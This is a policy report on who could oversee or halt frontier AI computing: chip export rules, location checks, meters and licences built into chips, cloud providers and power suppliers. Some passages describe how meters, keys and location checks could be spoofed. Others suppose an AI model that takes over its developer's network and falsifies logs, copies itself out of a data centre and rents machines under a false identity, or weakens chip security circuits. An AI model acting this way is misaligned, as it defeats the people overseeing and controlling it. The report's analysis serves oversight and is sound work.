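BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, usually called the foundry due diligence rule. The rule requires foundries and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre accelerator unless they have specific grounds to think otherwise.

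One such ground is the designer's identity. BIS keeps a list of "approved" designers it has vetted, and a looser "authorized" status broadly covers companies from friendly countries, whose orders the foundry must report. Another ground is size, if the foundry or an approved packaging firm confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so leading accelerators are far too big to qualify this way.

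It is unclear how strictly BIS has enforced the foundry rule. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House select committee on China, wrote to demand that BIS enforce it. Tom's Hardware reports that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. However, Morrison Foerster and BIS itself link that announcement to the AI Diffusion Rule, and Moolenaar complains in his letter only that the announcement "created ambiguity" about what foundries had to do.

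BIS amended the foundry rule in November 2026 instead of repealing it, so the rule is still in force. Designers in countries that face a licence requirement now have fewer ways to overcome the rule's presumption. A fast track through approved packaging firms has shrunk considerably, according to a Korean trade press report, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies in third countries, but the report also describes concern about the effect on Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms.

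Export rules do little to restrict OpenAI and Anthropic. TSMC could correctly presume that Jalapeño is a controlled accelerator, but a shipment from Taiwan to Texas still needs no American export licence. The foundry has to find out who designed the chips and where they are going, but it has no duty to ask what they will run.

### Chips that never leave the country

BIS controls exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A company that moves 10,000 accelerators between two buildings in Texas does none of these. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's press release on the November rule, gives the rule's purpose as preventing people from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. These rules were not written to address unsafe autonomous operation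 inside the United States.

The November rule is also lenient towards American companies abroad. Chips bound for the five newly listed countries need no licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the shipment. A developer that sends its own chips to its own data centre in Malaysia is exporting them even without a sale, so the reporting duty should apply. The US government could therefore know more about the accelerators an American developer keeps in Malaysia than about those it keeps in Texas.

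Domestic chip production weakens control over the supply chain, but mostly by removing a power that Taiwan would be very reluctant to use against its best customers over AI safety. Taiwan could at present hold up most of the world's advanced accelerators by refusing to export them. If SpaceX and Tesla get their Terafab factory working, chips could be made and installed without crossing a border, and Taiwan would lose that power over them. American export controls would lose very little force, since they don't stop chips from going to American users anyway.

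Domestic chip production would matter more under an international agreement, because each country would need to believe the others' chip counts. Imported chips leave customs records on both sides of a border, but a factory that supplies only its own country leaves records only there. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for governments to build the capacity to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, and asks how controls on specialised chips could help. Its open research questions include how long a country would need to start producing AI chips at home.

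The MATCH Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. The bill is aimed at China, but any country that makes its own chips still depends on foreign suppliers if it can't make the machines.

### Location checks, meters and licences inside the chip

Export licences and sales records mostly apply at delivery, which is the main weakness of using chip suppliers as checkpoints. Hardware-enabled mechanisms could fix this if they worked. These are features built into a chip that let someone verify or limit where or how it is used, including after delivery. The American think tanks CNAS and RAND both published proposals for such mechanisms in 2024.

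Location verification limits how far away a chip can be by timing its reply to a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The server then checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go there and back, so a reply after *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. A reply after 5 milliseconds, for example, puts it within 500 kilometres. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

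A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make it arrive sooner than the fibre allows. The key is the weak point, because someone who extracted it could put it in an ordinary computer at the approved address and use that computer to send replies for a chip in another country. The research centre CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is normally enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour, and the method doesn't show what the chip is doing.

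Usage metering would give inspectors some evidence of how a developer uses its chips. A circuit on each chip keeps a running total of the calculations it has done, in memory that ordinary software can't reset. At intervals the chip signs this total and sends it to an inspector, who adds up the figures for a whole cluster and compares them with what the developer has declared. For example, a cluster of 20,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed does about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. It would need almost five months to reach 10²⁶ operations, a total that some laws use to identify the largest training runs. If the developer had declared only small experiments, it would have to explain a total that large.

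But a meter can't easily distinguish a training run from a few months of heavy customer use. It would also be poor at detecting unsafe autonomous operation, because the few dozen chips that can run a single copy of a model would barely change the total for a large data centre.

Offline licensing can stop a chip from working. The authority writes and signs a short file, the licence, which contains the chip's identity and an allowance, such as a number of operations or hours. The chip checks the signature against a key set at the factory and counts down as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows sharply until someone loads a new licence. The chip also has to record which licences it has used, or the owner could load the same one twice. The scheme is "offline" because the chip needs no connection to the authority, and the licence can arrive on a memory stick.

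With offline licensing, an outsider could stop a running system without sending a command, by declining to renew its licence. However, the system could keep running until the licence expired, so with month-long licences a dangerous system could have weeks left. Hour-long licences would shorten that delay, but a fault at the licensing authority could then switch off a large part of the economy, and the authority's signing key would be a very attractive target for theft.

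### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking tool

Location verification is by far the closest of these features to general use. In 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Bill Foster, a congressman and physicist who has designed chips, planned a bill to track chips and prevent those without a proper export licence from booting up. Foster now co-sponsors a milder bill, the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It would require security mechanisms on advanced chips before export and require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

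According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate bill would make location verification compulsory 180 days after it became law. The Commerce Department would have a year to assess further mechanisms, including protection against tampering and "workload verification" (checking what kind of job a chip is doing). If it found them appropriate, it could require some of them within another two years. Workload verification would help most against unsafe AI, but it is several years away at best.

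Companies could satisfy even the location requirement with nothing more than their word. The draft that Congress was considering in November 2026 would accept written attestations, inspections of company facilities, or signals sent by the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Companies and lawmakers have argued mostly about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", but they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100 chips. The campaigners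 seem right that tracking is practical, because Nvidia already offers a tool that does much of it.

In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that estimates a chip's location from data the server reports about itself and from the delay in its communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The investor site Parameter described the early version as voluntary, with no means of intervening from outside. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (emerging cloud providers) outside the United States would have to use the tool, but it has given no date for the requirement. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs, a tiny share of those in use worldwide, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia says it will also continue to check customers'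 sites after delivery.

Nvidia acted under considerable pressure. A year earlier, it had lobbied to keep a related measure, the Gain AI Act, out of the annual defence bill. Now its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to face a televised Senate hearing on the company's compliance with export controls. At the hearing, he acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The company has also created the post of compliance chief, which will report to both Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Nvidia's monitoring therefore seems to depend on someone else who wants the information and can punish the company for not collecting it.

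Congress may soon make chip tracking compulsory. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His was the last approval the three bills needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), but they are not yet law. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three, said at the hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". That would include custom chips sent to a developer's data centre abroad, but not chips that stay in the country.

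### When the monitored company designs the monitor

If Congress extended these features to chips used inside the United States, a developer that made its own chips would also design the meter, instead of using one designed by another company as it would with an Nvidia GPU. It would write the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip's basic functions, and would probably control the secret keys. It could build a counter that skips certain operations, or keep copies of the keys and answer location checks from somewhere else. False readings could be worse than having no meter, because outsiders would believe them.

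The foundry seems poorly placed to verify the design. TSMC receives every chip's complete layout, but a layout consists of the shapes to print on each layer of the chip, and a foundry's ordinary checks test whether it can manufacture them. To find one counter designed to misreport among tens of billions of transistors, its engineers would need the original design code and a good idea of what to look for. In the Sophgo affair, TSMC made Huawei's accelerator without realising whose it was, or at least without stopping, so it seems unlikely to find a small trick in a customer's security circuits. It would also never see firmware that the developer changed after delivery.

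Broadcom would be better placed, since it works from the design code. However, the developer is its customer, and Broadcom may also be financing Anthropic. It would need a legal duty to report, and probably protection from losing the contract if it did.

An outside auditor could address much of this. It could read the design code, compare it with the layout sent to the foundry, and check that chips taken at random from the production line match. It could also run a job of known size on a chip and check the meter's total, which is much cheaper. A chip could still be designed to detect the test and meter accurately only then, as Volkswagen's diesel cars were designed to limit their emissions fully only during tests, so an auditor would have to use jobs that look like normal work.

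Another option is to take control of the monitor away from the developer. A third party could design a small security chip that every accelerator must carry, with keys that an auditor installs at the factory and firmware that nobody can change without two signatures. Sastry and colleagues consider a related idea, multiparty control, as a way to prevent risky training runs. The security chip would be slow to introduce because it has to be part of the accelerator's design long before that design goes to manufacturing. Developers would also object to an outsider's component in their most valuable machines, partly out of self-interest and partly because a flaw in it could give hackers a way into every accelerator at once.

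So the objection is strong against features that a developer designs and certifies by itself, but a law could deal with most of it by requiring independent checks. The objection is also much weaker if the danger is an AI system acting against its own developer, because the developer then wants an accurate meter as much as anyone, just as Google wants to know where its TPUs are. However, OpenAI's models helped to design Jalapeño, and a model that worked on a chip's security circuits could in theory weaken them. This risk is speculative, but it is a reason to have people outside the design process check those circuits even if everyone trusts the developer.

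### A few designers and one foundry

Custom chips could make regulation easier. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS as having "extremely constrained resources". To follow Nvidia's chips, BIS has to investigate resellers, neoclouds and shell companies in many countries. Only a handful of companies, all publicly known, have a serious custom accelerator, and nearly all of them use TSMC. A small agency could plausibly keep track of six designers and one or two foundries.

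The foundry due diligence rule already requires foundries and packaging firms, including foreign ones, to identify their customers and in some cases report on them. The US can regulate the foreign firms because its rules cover chips made abroad with American technology, and BIS kept that coverage when it repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. The US government could build on the due diligence rule by requiring these firms to report every large accelerator, whoever designed it and wherever it was going. If a packaging firm reported 100,000 finished chips and the developer registered 85,000, an inspector would know to ask about the other 15,000.

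This is a good argument for counting chips but a weaker one for stopping their use, because a dangerous model could run on properly registered chips. To stop it, the regulator would still need someone with access to the machines or a licensing feature inside them.

Concentration also works in the developers' favour. A government that regarded six companies as essential to the national economy might be slow to cut any of them off, and the November rule's exemption for American companies suggests that Washington is reluctant to restrict them. A single foundry helps a regulator only as long as developers need it. If Terafab succeeds, the designer and the foundry will have the same owner, so no independent foundry will be there to question the owner's suspicious orders.

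## Cloud providers and data centre landlords as overseers

Anyone who can switch off the machines can stop the model running on them, without any special feature in the chips. When a developer rents its computing, the compute provider can do this. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes making it part of the provider's job, and compares compute providers to banks, which have to check who their customers are, keep records and help to block illegal payments. A regulator could then oversee many AI developers through a few cloud companies that already deal with them every day.

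### Securing, recording, verifying and enforcing

The proposal gives providers four jobs: security, record-keeping, verification and enforcement. Providers' current protection of their buildings and networks would probably stop an opportunistic thief but not a hostile state, so Heim and colleagues want stricter standards for providers that hold leading models. Providers would keep records of who rented which machines and for how long, so that investigators can trace an accident to the people responsible. Verification could include checking a customer's identity or its claim that it is training several small models and not one large one. Enforcement ranges from slowing down a suspicious job to closing the account. A provider could also withhold the machines for a very large training run until the customer proved that it had notified the government.

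Among cloud customers, these duties would cover only those with enough computing power to build or run the most advanced models. They would also cover companies that supply their own computing power, since Heim and colleagues don't want a technology company to escape the rules by calling its usage internal. That matters more now that developers are moving into their own data centres, but the comparison with banks doesn't fit these companies, because a bank reports on its customers and they would be reporting on themselves.

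### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Billing records are the most dependable evidence, because a customer can hardly falsify them. They show how many accelerators a customer had and for how long, which gives a rough ceiling on the calculations it could have done. The estimate is *N × P × u × t*: the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the share of that speed a customer typically achieves, and the time in seconds. For 40,000 H100s, each capable of 990 trillion operations per second, running at 34% of their peak for 90 days, it comes to about 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in some laws. (Heim and colleagues say such a run would take around 60,000 H100s, so they may have assumed a lower peak speed.)

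To find out what kind of job a customer ran, a provider can look at power use and traffic between machines, which it already monitors to keep the service running. Heim and colleagues expected a leading training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of accelerators busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication among them and little traffic to the internet. Classifiers trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs have reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads with ten different architectures. For other kinds of heavy computing, some classifiers have done about as well using only power consumption. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than in a real data centre. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

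The provider doesn't normally look at the customer's code or data, and its terms of service generally forbid it. So it can't tell which model is running, whether the model passed a safety test, or what users are asking it to do. An AI agent that answers letters and one that breaks into a bank's computers are both running inference, and their power readings may look much the same.

This also makes enforcement clumsy. A provider can easily close an account, but Heim and colleagues conclude that it can't currently single out a dangerous model, such as one spreading like a computer worm, without seeing code or data. To stop one model at a large developer, the provider might have to cut off a service that millions of people use.

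Confidential computing could let a developer prove to a regulator that it had run a particular safety test, without handing over the model. Many recent processors, including the H100, can run a program inside a sealed area that the cloud provider can't read, and can produce a signed statement about what ran there. In 2024 nobody had fully proven these methods in commercial use. They also depend on the developer's cooperation, because the sealed area can hide whatever the developer doesn't want to reveal.

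A customer that wants to hide a large training run can divide it among several providers. Anthropic already spreads its work over several suppliers for ordinary commercial reasons, so none of them sees all of its computing. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers submit standard reports, which a regulator could add up. They also suggest measuring the rate of use, not just the total, so that a customer couldn't stay below the limit by training part of a model with each provider.

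### Rules about foreign customers

The United States came close to adopting part of this idea in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify foreign customers' identities and report on large AI training. The Secretary of Commerce could have barred customers from certain countries or put conditions on their accounts. American developers, including all those discussed so far, would not have counted as foreign customers.

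The rule was based on two executive orders. Donald Trump signed the first on 19 January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who use American servers. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI added the reports on training. The i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, called the proposal "sweeping" and asked Commerce to reconsider it. Other critics had already objected to identifying every foreign customer, however small, because they thought it would invade privacy and hurt American cloud companies without stopping many hackers.

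Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the policy database AGORA, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy of the text from that March. Commerce does not appear to have finalised the rule since.

Biden's order also required any company with a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s, to report the cluster's existence and location if its machines were connected by a fast enough network. This duty would have mattered more for developers with their own data centres, because it fell on the cluster's owner and a developer could not have avoided it by leaving the cloud. It lapsed with the rest of the order.

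Since then, American lawmakers have concentrated on Chinese customers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences for remote use of controlled chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill was still before Congress at the end of July, when the law firm Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. Even without the bill, the BIS rule of November 2026 covers some rented computing, because it requires licences for the chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies.

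None of this obliges a provider to report on an American developer, and existing law may discourage it. The sponsors of another bill, the Cloud Security Act, said in June 2026 that current law prevents cloud companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government, which leaves the companies unsure what they may report. The bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers linked to adversaries of the United States, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a story by the news agency IANS. It would not cover reports about an American developer without such links.

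### How Microsoft cut off Unit 8200

Providers can also enforce their own contracts without waiting for a law. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency. The unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank in Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Microsoft's terms of service forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

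The project began after a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive and the unit's commander, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carried The Guardian's account. Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli defence ministry in May 2025 without cutting off the unit (Microsoft, 2025). It acted only after The Guardian and two partner publications exposed the project on 6 August, announcing a new review on 15 August and the cut-off on 25 September, about four years after the project began. Employees and investors had also been pressing the company over its work for the Israeli military.

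Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers never opened the customer's files. He said they used the company's own business records, which showed the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. This is much the kind of evidence that Heim and colleagues thought providers could use, and it supported parts of The Guardian's story. Microsoft had presumably held most of these records for years, but they became useful once outsiders had told the company what to look for. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

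The recordings were gone by the time Microsoft acted. The unit appears to have moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, more than a month before the cut-off. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud, and Amazon did not comment. The ministry remained a Microsoft customer. A spokesperson for critics of the contract complained that Microsoft had disabled "a small subset of services to only one unit" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

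Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026 with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The company promised better reviews before it signs national-security contracts and said employees could now report concerns anonymously through a new channel. But The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* points out that nobody had examined the contents of the military data.

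The legal publication Lawfare takes the episode as evidence that private companies, as well as governments, may use "kill switches". Microsoft did act against a powerful customer, but slowly, and the customer could move elsewhere. An AI developer could move its model even faster, since a leading model's weights probably take up a few terabytes at most. Finding another provider with enough free accelerators would be much harder, and during a shortage the search could keep the developer's main service offline for months. A model acting on its own would have less trouble, because it could run on far fewer accelerators.

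### From a rented cluster to an owned campus

Microsoft operated the machines, so it could cut off the unit. A landlord usually provides the building, power and cooling, while the tenant installs and runs the computers. OpenAI would have this arrangement with SB Energy if it leases the data centre that The Information described. The landlord charges for space and electricity, so it has no record of how many hours each chip worked. Its meters may give a rough idea of the kind of work going on inside, but a reading for the whole building combines the power use of many jobs.

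A landlord could physically cut the power, but a lease worth billions of dollars would probably allow this only in an emergency or if the tenant stopped paying. A landlord that cut the power because of a suspicion about a model would risk a very large claim for damages and would upset its lenders.

A cloud provider can see less of what a customer is computing when the customer uses custom chips, even if the chips sit in the provider's own building. Heim and colleagues note that reading a chip's internal counters may require the chip designer's software, and that a classifier built for one kind of hardware may not work on another. Microsoft is due to house some of OpenAI's Jalapeño chips, so it might need OpenAI's help to work out what they are doing. It could still measure their power use and network traffic.

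When a developer owns the whole campus, it holds all of these records itself. If it also generates its own electricity, even the utility's meter may show little of the site's power use.

| | Rented cluster | Leased building, developer's own machines | Wholly owned campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | The provider has billing, power and network records; the developer has logs of what its models do | The developer has nearly everything; the landlord has electricity readings | The developer has everything; a utility, if there is one, knows the total power supplied |
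| Physical access | The provider's staff | The developer's staff, plus the landlord's staff for power, cooling and perhaps security | The developer's staff and any contractors it lets in |
| Ability to cut service | The provider can close the account or switch off the machines | The landlord can cut the power, but the lease probably limits when | The developer; outsiders need a legal order or control of the electricity supply |

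Many sites fall between these columns. Anthropic Direct, for example, relies on outside partners to manage its data centres, so other companies' employees will be inside every day. They might notice an unexplained rush to install machines. But they would not be able to see what the models were doing, and they would probably be bound by confidentiality agreements and have no duty to report.

### Suppliers who are also investors and rivals

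Google runs its Gemini models in its own data centres, so it never had an outside compute provider that could switch them off. Anthropic has outside providers, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also its investors and competitors. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that American and British competition authorities were already examining ties between cloud companies and AI developers. They expected their proposal for oversight through cloud providers to have little effect on competition. They may well be right, but the ties could considerably weaken that oversight.

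Anthropic has promised its suppliers more than half a trillion dollars, and Amazon and Google have each agreed to invest billions in it. A provider that closed Anthropic's account would lose revenue and reduce the value of any shares it held in Anthropic. Microsoft had far less at stake with Unit 8200, but it acted only when a newspaper investigation prompted it to.

Rivalry gives a cloud company a motive to shut down a competing model, but doing so would look suspicious and might lead to an antitrust case, even if the company had good evidence to justify it. The company would therefore have reason to hesitate when outsiders wanted it to act quickly.

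These conflicts matter much less if someone else makes the decision. A cloud company might be a poor judge of whether Claude is dangerous, but it could reliably close an account on a regulator's order. It could also keep trustworthy records of machine hours, because it has no reason to undercount hours it bills for. So the proposal works best when providers record usage and carry out orders, rather than judging developers they partly own.

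### The check that developers leave behind

No compute provider appears to have cut off a leading AI developer over the safety of its models, and no American law requires one to. The provider was therefore a potential check on a reckless developer more than a working one. It could cut off the developer's computing, but it saw only part of what the developer was doing, had no duty to act and had strong financial reasons not to. A developer that moves to its own campus mainly removes a future government's option of placing oversight duties on the provider. The government could place those duties on the campus's owner instead, as Biden's order did, but it would then need inspectors to confirm what a provider would have recorded anyway.

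The loss is more concrete if an AI system acts against its developer. A provider keeps billing records and power readings on its own computers, so a model that had taken over the developer's network could falsify the developer's logs and still leave an accurate record with the provider. If the developer owned the whole campus, the model might be able to reach both sets of records. A developer could recover much of this protection by paying another company to measure power and network traffic independently, which would not require access to the models.

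Cloud companies would have a different role if a model copied itself out of the data centre and rented machines under a false name. Heim and colleagues' proposed scheme would probably miss it, because a few dozen chips are far too few to attract attention. The 2024 rule might have done better, since it would have required providers to identify even small foreign customers, which was the part critics disliked most. But a model that convincingly posed as an American customer could have avoided those checks. Vertical integration would not affect this kind of oversight, because providers would be checking their other customers, wherever the developer kept its own machines.

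## How AI developers buy, finance and own power plants

A data centre cannot run without electricity, so its power supplier could in principle shut down the models running there, even if the developer owns the building and the chips. Besides buying from the local utility, developers now sign contracts with particular power plants, pay for new ones, put generators on their campuses and buy energy companies. These arrangements give a developer more say over when it gets power, but only some change who can cut off the supply.

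### From a utility bill to an energy company

Meta will get power for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana in the traditional way, from a utility. Entergy Louisiana is adding gas plants to supply the campus over the grid, and in August 2025 the state's utility regulator approved the first three, which total about 2.3 gigawatts. The SemiAnalysis report *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) notes that Entergy, not Meta, also holds the contract to transport the gas. The new pipeline should open in February 2028. Entergy will know how much electricity the campus uses and will be able to disconnect it.

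A developer gets somewhat more control by signing a long-term contract to buy a plant's output. The plant's owner can then borrow against that contract to build or repair the plant. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a closed reactor of about 835 megawatts at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor is not running yet, but its owner, Constellation Energy, aims to generate electricity before the end of 2027 (Acharya, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*, 2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished its environmental review in September (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026).

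Under the contract, the reactor will feed the public grid rather than a private cable to Microsoft, and Microsoft's data centres will draw from the grid like any other customer. In June 2026 federal energy regulators let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of grid connection rights to the reactor from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). Microsoft's computers would keep running if the reactor shut down, but the reactor couldn't power a data centre that a utility had disconnected.

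Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* names Google as another backer of reactor restarts. In 2025 Amazon and Meta signed contracts for power from reactors already running at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania and Clinton in Illinois. Those contracts carry much less risk of delay than restarts, but they add little new electricity.

A developer can also put its own money into a new plant. In July 2026 Google agreed to invest in a solar project in Arkansas with the developer Cypress Creek and to buy its power. *Google inks deal for massive Arkansas solar and storage project* (Johnson, 2026) gives the project's planned size as 2.5 gigawatts, with 2.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries, and its target date as 2029. This plant will feed the regional grid too. Its batteries will hold about 70 minutes of its full output, so it could not power a data centre overnight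 by itself.

Behind-the-meter generators stand at or beside the site they power, and their electricity doesn't pass through the utility's meter. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has a 360-megawatt gas plant with ten turbines. In March 2026, Simon used a thermal camera to film one of them running (*This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*, 2026). OpenAI didn't build the plant. The campus's developer is Crusoe, a data centre company.

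At Stargate Frontier, another OpenAI campus in Texas, the generators belong to a different kind of company. VoltaGrid installs engines at the customer's site and sells the electricity under long contracts. Holbrook and colleagues call such firms the new "BTM utilities". *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the state gave VoltaGrid a permit in November 2026 for 620 gas engines with a total capacity of 2,582 megawatts. OpenAI will still have an outside power supplier there, but it will be a private one with very few other customers nearby.

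Anthropic had planned to buy electricity from OnePWR Solutions, a Texas supplier that had ordered 1.7 gigawatts of Caterpillar generators but needed money to pay for them. In September 2026, Anthropic instead took over the orders and the installation work for $3.4 billion, according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Nobody has said publicly where the generators will go.

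Google has gone furthest, by buying a whole energy developer. Its parent company agreed to pay $4.75 billion in cash for Intersect and to take on its debt (Alphabet, 2025). The deal closed on 10 March 2026 (Cleary Gottlieb, *Alphabet Completes $4.75 Billion Acquisition of Intersect Power*, 2026). Google got Intersect's staff and several gigawatts of projects in development or under construction. Intersect's investors kept the plants that were already operating and moved the grid-connected business into a new company, IPX Power (Energy-Storage.news, *Google completes US$4.75 billion Intersect Power acquisition*). In June 2026 Google and Intersect launched a site in the Texas Panhandle that will combine a data centre with more than a gigawatt of wind, solar, batteries and gas (Patel, *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center*, 2026).

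| Kind of deal | Case | Size | Status in December 2026 | Who could cut the data centre's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility supply | Meta and Entergy Louisiana, 2025 | About 2.3 GW in the first three plants | Gas pipeline due in February 2028 | Entergy |
| Purchase contract | Microsoft and Constellation, 2024 | About 835 MW | Reactor due to restart in 2027 | The utility serving each Microsoft data centre |
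| Financing a new plant | Google and Cypress Creek, 2026 | 2.5 GW, plus batteries | Due in 2029 | The utility serving each Google data centre |
| Behind-the-meter power | Crusoe's gas plant for OpenAI in Abilene | 360 MW | Running, at least in part | Crusoe, or whoever supplies the gas; the grid only for power the site imports |
| Owning an energy company | Alphabet and Intersect, 2025–26 | $4.75 billion plus debt | Purchase complete, projects still being developed | Google, plus any gas supplier or utility the site relies on |

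### Announced plants and working ones

Developers had announced more than 100 behind-the-meter gas plants at American data centres by October 2026, with over 115 gigawatts of capacity. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) cites the research firm Cleanview, which counted only 4.9 gigawatts in operation, about 4% of the announced capacity, and 15.8 under construction. Thomas's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (2026) reports that operating capacity nearly doubled between June and October, and that Anthropic went from an insignificant buyer to one of the largest.

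Holbrook and colleagues prefer to count equipment orders that buyers can't easily cancel, and they found 75 gigawatts of such orders for behind-the-meter AI computing. These orders are better evidence than press releases, but the generators still need gas, a site and people to install them. Permits can also be misleading. Nexus Hubbard, a campus in Texas, has applied for a permit for 5,230 megawatts of generators but has contracted enough gas for only about 750.

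Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the energy investor Jigar Shah expects much of the planned off-grid capacity will never be built. Even if he is right, the plants already operating or under construction total more than 20 gigawatts, which is enough to matter for oversight if those sites can run without a utility.

### How many accelerators one gigawatt can run

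The number of accelerators depends on how much electricity each one needs, including its share of everything around it. If *P* is the power available, *c* the chip's own rating, *s* its share of the processors, memory and networking, and *f* the factor for cooling and electrical losses, the number is:

*N* = *P* ÷ ((*c* + *s*) × *f*)

One gigawatt can run about 440,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are rated at 1,400 watts each. This estimate assumes that other electronics add 500 watts per chip and that cooling and losses add 20% to the total, so each chip needs 1,900 × 1.2 = 2,280 watts. Assuming 400 watts and 10% instead gives about 505,000 chips, while 600 watts and 30% gives about 385,000. One gigawatt can run about 850,000 of OpenAI's Jalapeño chips at 1.18 kilowatts each, or about 700,000 if that figure leaves out cooling.

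On a campus without a grid connection, a gigawatt of generators runs far fewer accelerators than this. Stargate Frontier's computers will use 1.4 gigawatts, but VoltaGrid's permit covers almost twice as much generating capacity, presumably because the site needs spare engines to cover repairs and breakdowns, as well as power for cooling. At that ratio, if the electronics use 1,900 watts per accelerator, each gigawatt of engines supports only about 285,000 GB300s. News reports often treat generating capacity and computing load as the same.

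A power supplier would have limited ability to stop a model that escapes. One copy might need a few dozen accelerators, which would use less than 100 kilowatts, and an ordinary diesel generator could supply that.

### Why developers don't wait for the grid

A grid connection can take as long as a decade. Before approving one, planners study whether the new load needs extra transmission lines or larger transformers, and any that are needed then have to be built. Musfika Mishi of the consultancy BloombergNEF, cited by Newsroom America, considers speed the biggest motive for on-site power. That would explain why developers choose it even though it generally costs more than a grid connection.

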